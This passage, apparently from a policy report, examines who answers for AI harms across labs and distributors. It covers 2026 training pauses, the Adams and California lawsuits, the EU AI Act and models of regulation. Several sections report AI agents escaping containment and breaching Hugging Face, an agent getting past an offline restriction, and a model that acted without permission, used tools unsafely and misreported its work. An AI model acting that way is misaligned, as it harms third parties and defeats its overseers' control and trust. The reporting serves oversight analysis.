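These accounts identify no decision-makers by role except the on-call staff who let the test continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the training pause, attributes the decision to "we" throughout, and the company's September account of restarting the large run also uses "we". Altman has the final say over releases under the Preparedness Framework, so he probably approved the largest decisions, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in those posts. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run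 and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff were unsure about both in June.

The August pause delayed some of OpenAI's work but did not stop all of it. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and try to break into them. It also extended its monitoring to every test and training run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Yicai reported that smaller experiments continued and that Altman still expected to launch a new model soon, because the pause would mainly delay later ones.

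Altman said OpenAI was keeping a commitment to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The two reasons for the pause were the breach and a finding that Astra, which had played no part in the breach, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Two months earlier, the government had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

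Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of committing to a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yicai quoted more skeptical people online, who asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had met its own standards. Some suspected the pause was marketing, and others wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

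A pause would have been poorly timed as marketing. Yicai, citing foreign media, reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that the company was falling behind Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders accepted a delay when investors wanted faster growth, though this doesn't prove that they had only safety in mind.

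The new safeguards were needed on September 20, when an agent in training got past a restriction meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This was much faster than the three weeks between the June alert and the first stops in July. But the procedure OpenAI had described in August called for staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Either this alert had a lower priority or staff missed the deadline.

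### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it, because of the results of its own tests. Jain said the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. In some tests it carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of its work.

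Jain also described a trade-off that helps explain the July breach. Users want an agent that keeps working when a task gets difficult, but such an agent may also look for ways around a restriction, as the agents in ExploitGym did. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up than earlier models. OpenAI decided to keep the underlying model and try to correct its behaviour in later versions, rather than market the extra persistence as an improvement.

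The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credited the company with making the right choice but considered it "negligent and naive" to let any private company make such choices. He pointed out that competitors had strong reasons to exploit the delay and that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models. A government that could assess models before release would not lose customers by blocking one.

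Jackson's argument is stronger for releasing models than for testing them. A regulator that examined GPT-6.1 Astra before its October launch might well have reached the same conclusion as Jain. But it would have had no launch to examine in July, because OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the attack.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also halted cyber tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. It had withdrawn its general promise to pause in February, so no rule required it to stop. This is some evidence that a lab may pause even after giving up a pledge to do so, though this pause was short and followed three break-ins.

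Meta's response is harder to connect to its breach. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The example suited his argument because it implied that each company could be trusted to decide for itself.

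### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google could do as distributors

In its accounts of the breach and the pauses, OpenAI mentions help from the security firm CrowdStrike and an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. It does not mention any demand from Microsoft or Amazon, or any suspension of sales. This omission is weak evidence of what the distributors did, because OpenAI would have had little reason to publicise a private complaint from its largest corporate partners.

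Amazon's sales give a better indication of how it responded. It began offering OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and added the more capable GPT-6 Cyber in December. Whatever Amazon asked OpenAI in private, the breach did not end their plans to sell these models together. Amazon had shown in June that it could raise concerns about a supplier, when it told the White House about a weakness in Claude Fable 5.

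One difference between the two cases partly excuses Amazon. Any customer might have exploited the weakness in Fable 5, but the Hugging Face agents were running without the safeguards that customers' versions had. OpenAI later judged that those safeguards would have prevented the breach. It also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A distributor could reasonably have concluded that the product it sold was much safer than the model OpenAI had been testing.

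But that conclusion depended on OpenAI's own figures. It also left out the research model, which no distributor sold or could withdraw. Microsoft and Amazon could have affected that model only indirectly, by threatening to withhold money or computing power from OpenAI, whose success they were counting on.

Google sold Claude and held a stake in Anthropic, but it had also had a breach of its own. It presumably understood better than a company that only resold models how such a test could go wrong. It would also have had trouble publicly criticising Anthropic's three intrusions while its own May incident remained undisclosed.

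### The embedded assessors

On September 12 Altman matched a pledge by Anthropic to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, but embedded evaluators would also be able to see training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack had begun.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It gave them different tasks, according to thezvi:

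- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

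The assessors will not have the same access as employees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally. Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns from an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it.

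Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to and has set different terms for each group. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but some former employees made similar complaints. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, said the programme treats assessors as contractors hired for particular jobs. Mikita Balesni said that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's pledge.

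The restriction on conversations may be the most damaging. Staff made some of the worst mistakes before the July breach, such as the on-call decision in June and the failure to tell security leaders about the message board. An assessor could read every model's output and still not learn why staff had let a test continue. Thezvi pointed out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might have raised doubts.

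OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the industry has no established standard for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relayed an NPR report. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI's initial arrangements fell short of the standard set by Altman's pledge, although the reply is partly fair and a trial may need limits that a permanent programme would not.

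Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September. The next day he said that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He will see more than the assessors do, and the board can reverse a release decision, but he has only one vote.

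### Could outside review have prevented the breaches?

The 2026 pauses show that the labs held the most important power, the ability to stop a model during training. OpenAI used this power repeatedly and gave up time, computing and a planned launch. A distributor could at most have declined to sell the finished model months later.

The less favourable reading is that labs stop only after someone has been harmed. This fits well with what happened in July, when OpenAI left the tests running through several warnings and stopped them after its agents had broken into another company. August and September fit less well, because OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over test results, although neither model had attacked anyone. But those decisions followed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI might have been less strict about the same results in the spring.

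Whether outside reviewers would have prevented the breach depends on when they arrived and what they could see. OpenAI had left some of its best safeguards out of the cyber tests, and a reviewer who asked in May or June which ones were running might have found the gap quickly. Spotting the agents' activity as it happened would have been much harder. Even in an inquiry after the attack, with six days on site, METR and Redwood Research had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the output of these agents was often wrong or missing important details.

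Outside review before release would not have been enough, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model that did most of the damage. A reviewer would have needed access to internal research, and someone would have needed the authority to stop a test that the on-call staff had decided to continue.

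## Who answers for harm when one company builds the model and another sells it

Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have a stronger reason to check the models they sell if they had to pay for harm the models cause. Courts have not yet settled whether they must. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, raised part of the question by suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI over her death.

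### The Adams lawsuit

Adams lived with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That December, First County Bank, the executor of her estate, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft, and 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), the complaint alleges that the chatbot accepted Soelberg's delusions and built on them, listing more than ten attempts on his life and telling him that his mother's printer was a surveillance device. The bank wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards.

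Much of the case concerns OpenAI. The bank alleges that Altman overrode the safety team to launch GPT-4o early and that OpenAI stopped requiring the model to reject users' false premises. Its narrower claim against Microsoft is that the company approved the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025) and benefited from a model it "endorsed and helped bring to market" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

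These allegations concern Microsoft's part in the decision to release the model, not anything it sold Soelberg, who used ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself. There is little public evidence of that part. In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment", which suggests that they helped but not that they could have blocked the release. If the Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-4o, its records would be much better evidence. The bank could demand them during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

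The bank would also have to connect the short testing to the deaths. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week looked for catastrophic capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Another month of those tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a man with delusions. The bank would have a better argument if Microsoft's own reviewers, who were supposed to consider harm to individual users, had seen the model and raised no concern.

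Suing Microsoft for approving the release could discourage other distributors from asking how labs test their models. A distributor that never asked would be harder to accuse of knowing that the tests were too short. If courts punished only the companies that took part in reviews, other distributors might avoid reviews to protect themselves.

### The defences and the state of the case

OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still improving how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Fortune. Microsoft could argue that it did not run ChatGPT, that it had no dealings with Soelberg, and that investing in OpenAI or helping with safety did not make it the model's manufacturer.

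OpenAI's main legal defence, that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, could also help Microsoft. American product liability law allows people to sue over a defective product without proving carelessness, but it traditionally doesn't cover services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in related cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument to a Florida court in October 2026, in three suits over a mass shooting, and added that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information.

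The family of Adam Raine, the teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, argues that ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family calls it defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If courts agree, companies that only sell models could be at risk, because California law can hold every seller of a defective product liable. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court applied that rule to Amazon over a laptop battery that another company had sold through its website. A plaintiff's lawyer would compare a model sold on Bedrock to that battery, though the two differ in many ways.

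The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager's death. In 2025 the judge allowed claims over the chatbot's design to go ahead. She also allowed claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the chatbot. Lawyers disagree about whether she found that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of the design claims. National Law Review interprets the ruling that way, while an article on Mondaq describes the question as open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so it did not establish when a technology supplier must pay.

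The Adams case is now one of twelve that California has coordinated in San Francisco, as the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) shows. The lawyers asked for coordination in November 2025, before the bank sued, and the court held a hearing on January 30, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle the early stages of similar cases together, but it does not decide who was at fault. No court appears to have ruled on Microsoft's liability since.

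Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court that December (Legal Newsline, *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case as a duplicate. The judge refused in April 2026 because whether ChatGPT caused a suicide is a different question from whether it caused a killing (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, 2026).

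### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It names no distributor, but it also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets the state add others later.

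California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

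The state sued only OpenAI, which makes sense because the case concerns training and testing, which happened before Microsoft or Amazon had anything to sell. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, about what OpenAI took in every four minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A court could count violations differently, but the state's other demands still matter more. It wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

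In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be true, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had breaches too, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI ignored known dangers. No court has ruled on the allegations.

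The breaches could also make it harder for other companies to argue that they could not have foreseen similar harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. On that view, a distributor that sells AI agents after the summer of 2026 could hardly claim it was unforeseeable that an agent might exceed its instructions.

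### Who has which duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties before anyone is hurt, and it divides them by what each company does.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A lab that releases a new model | Document the model, tell companies building on it what it can and can't do, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A lab with one of the most capable models | All of the above, plus test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
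| Provider of an AI system | Microsoft, for a Copilot product built on an OpenAI model | Tell people they are dealing with AI; for high-risk uses such as hiring, also manage risks, test the system and design it for human oversight |
| Deployer | A bank that uses the system to screen job applicants | For high-risk uses, follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

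The EU AI Act's duties for models have applied since August 2025. The EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so for now the Act requires much more of labs than of the companies that sell the labs' models for sensitive uses.

The Act also has a "distributor" category, but it covers companies that pass on finished AI systems rather than models alone, so a cloud company that lists another company's model unchanged seems to have few duties for the model itself. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful because it has no separate name for companies between the developer and the user that adapt a model for a particular purpose.

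A company that buys an AI system becomes its provider, and takes on a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to meet the provider's duties for that tool.

The test for models is more mechanical. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If a lab used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ modifying it to become the provider of the modified version. That company would then be responsible for the modification, while the lab would remain responsible for the original.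 Microsoft uses the same fraction to decide which retrained models its own safety framework covers.

This test is a better measure of effort than of danger. A company can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that computing, so it could make the model far more dangerous without becoming its provider.

Reed and colleagues explain why it is hard to put all the responsibility on one company. The lab knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know about those weaknesses. Companies may keep what they know confidential or may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also appear only when several companies' technologies work together. The paper recommends allocating responsibility according to what each company knew and could control, while keeping the company that uses the AI primarily answerable in regulated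 fields. The rule is reasonable, although Microsoft funded the research project and would benefit from some versions of it.

### American state laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

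Both laws focus on the company that trained the model. Microsoft would have duties under them if it trained a sufficiently large model itself, but not simply for selling OpenAI's. Unlike the European law, the California law does not require labs to give technical information to companies building on their models, so a distributor in the United States depends on its contract for any technical information the lab has not made public.

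A second California law, AB 316, applies more widely. It stops any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it wasn't careless or that something else caused the harm, and Microsoft and OpenAI could blame each other.

Microsoft and Amazon were not among the companies that signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft and Amazon therefore avoided no legal duty by not signing, but they also made no promise about the models they build or sell.

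### How contracts move the risk

Where the law is unsettled, responsibility for harm depends in large part on the companies' contracts. These can shift responsibility through an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's legal costs), a usage policy or a disclaimer.

Indemnities mostly cover copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, provided they "used the guardrails and content filters we have built into our products". This condition gives customers a financial reason to leave safety features on. But the promise would not help a hospital whose patient was harmed after a Copilot product gave bad advice.

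Usage policies put responsibility on the customer. A business that buys Claude must agree not to use it for prohibited purposes, and Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit the customer's purpose. On Bedrock, AWS helps enforce the lab's policy. If a customer breaks the rules and someone is hurt, both the lab and the cloud company can cite the customer's agreement to follow them.

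Disclaimers are broadest in consumer terms. OpenAI offers ChatGPT "as is" and limits its liability to a user to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. In its October 2025 terms for its consumer chatbot, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people to use it at their own risk. Microsoft was also advertising Copilot as a help with everyday work, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

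These terms bind only the people who accepted them. Suzanne Adams did not agree to OpenAI's terms by living with someone who used ChatGPT, so a limit of $100 should not stop her estate from recovering more. Similarly, a clause requiring OpenAI to cover Microsoft's losses would determine which company finally paid the estate, but the estate could still sue both. The full agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft would bear any of the cost.

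### What each company can see

Responsibility can also disappear when companies don't know who else is in the supply chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit of what one company can see along the chain the "accountability horizon". A hospital usually knows who sold it a piece of software, but it may not know which model the software uses, which cloud runs the model, or who labelled the training data. The hospital can't question a company it doesn't know about, and that company may not know that the hospital exists.

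Even close partners can lose track of what the other is doing, as OpenAI's safety staff reportedly did when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. Researchers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals. Companies would use those deals to agree on who must warn whom.

Engineers may also believe that safety is somebody else's job. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think they had the power, skills or responsibility to answer the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Some assumed that whoever came before or after them in the chain would deal with possible harms.

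Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts whose makers don't need to know about the whole. This is good engineering because it lets a programmer improve a search tool without understanding every product that uses it. But an engineer who thinks about harm the same way may decide that anything outside the module is not their responsibility. Microsoft's security desk similarly sent Shane Jones to OpenAI with his report about DALL·E 3.

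Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and engineers don't usually decide whether to release a product. Still, the study suggests that a longer checklist wouldn't solve the problem, because most checklists assume that one person knows and controls the whole system. Widder and Nafus recommend asking people to take responsibility from their own position in the process, including for their dealings with the teams before and after them. For Microsoft's security desk, that could have meant following up on Jones's report until someone at one of the companies accepted it.

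The people harmed need different things from the companies in the chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Adams's estate can now get only compensation for her death, but the safeguards it wants might prevent other deaths.

Hopkins and colleagues also argue that bargaining power affects who gets a remedy. Large customers can influence their suppliers, but individuals often can't see who those suppliers are. For example, business customers got Anthropic to change its data rules for Fable 5, while Jones got little response from Microsoft until he wrote to the government.

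### Why a weak rule can make AI less safe

Governments can require the companies that adapt AI models to make them safe, but Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari found that this can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The specialist could be Microsoft adapting GPT-4 for Bing.

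The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The company building the general-purpose model then chooses how safe and how capable to make it, and the specialist chooses how much to improve it. The companies share the revenue under a split they negotiated in advance. Each wants the finished product to be safe enough to sell, but would prefer that the other pay for making it safe.

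A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a weak rule can do damage. Suppose capability stays the same and each unit of safety adds $8 million to sales, which the companies share equally. One unit of safety work costs a company $0.5 million, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so four units cost $8 million and seven cost $24.5 million.

| Rule | Lab's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Total safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
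|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | $24 million | $24 million |
| The specialist's product must reach 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | $28 million | $3.5 million |
| The lab must reach 5 and the product 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | $27.5 million | $27.5 million |

Without a rule, each company does four units of safety work, because a fifth would cost it $4.5 million and earn it only $4 million. A rule requiring the specialist's product to reach 7 lowers the product's safety from 8 to 7, because the lab knows that the specialist must meet the requirement whatever the lab does. The lab therefore does no safety work, which saves it $8 million and loses it only $4 million in sales. The specialist does all seven units itself because a small profit is better than none.

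In this example, a requirement of 5 would change nothing, because the lab would lose too much revenue by stopping its work, while a requirement of 9 would raise safety. Rules for both companies do better still. Each company earns more than it did without regulation, because neither can leave the work to the other. In the full model, rules can also benefit both companies if they are strong enough and cover both.

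Laufer and colleagues did not measure real companies, and their model treats safety as something either company can add. That fits a content filter better than it fits dangerous knowledge learned in training, which a distributor can't remove without the AI's weights. A rule covering only distributors could be even worse than their model predicts, because it would require fixes they can't make. The EU regulates both labs and the companies building on their models, which is closer to the approach Laufer and colleagues' model supports than the American state laws are. But while the high-risk duties are on hold, much of what the EU requires of the companies building on labs' models does not yet apply.

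### How much a second check is worth

A distributor's own review can catch faults that the lab missed, but only if it doesn't just repeat the lab's work. Suppose the lab's check misses 20 of a model's 100 faults. A distributor that relies on the lab's results will pass all 20 on to its customers. If it runs an independent check that misses 30% of faults, it will catch 14 of the 20 and pass on 6.

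Independence here means that the distributor is no more likely to miss a fault when the lab has missed it. This condition is difficult to meet because companies often use the same standard tests and some faults are hard for anyone to find.

| What happens | Calculation | Faults that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor relies on the lab | 20 | 20 |
| The distributor runs an independent check | 20 × 0.30 | 6 |
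| It uses similar tests and misses 80% of what the lab missed | 20 × 0.80 | 16 |
| Its check is independent, but it fixes only half of the faults it finds | 6 + 7 | 13 |
| Its check is independent, but the lab relaxes and misses 40% | 40 × 0.30 | 12 |

In the third case, the distributor can still miss only 30 of the 100 faults, so its check would appear just as good. But the check adds much less, because it mostly finds faults the lab has already found. The fourth case resembles a distributor that sees a weakness and sells the model anyway. Microsoft may have done this with DeepSeek's R1, if its tests found how rarely the model refused harmful requests.

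The last case is a milder version of the problem in Laufer and colleagues' model. A lab that knows someone else will check its work may do less checking itself. Customers are still better off than with the lab's original check alone, unless the lab starts to miss at least two-thirds of the faults.

Whether the distributor pays for this work depends partly on whether it has to pay for the harm. An independent check keeps 14 faults from reaching customers. If each fault would lead to $1 million in damages and the distributor had to pay half, the check would save it $7 million, and it should be willing to spend up to that much. If the lab or the customer had to pay all the damages, the distributor's only reasons to run the check would be concern for its customers or its reputation.
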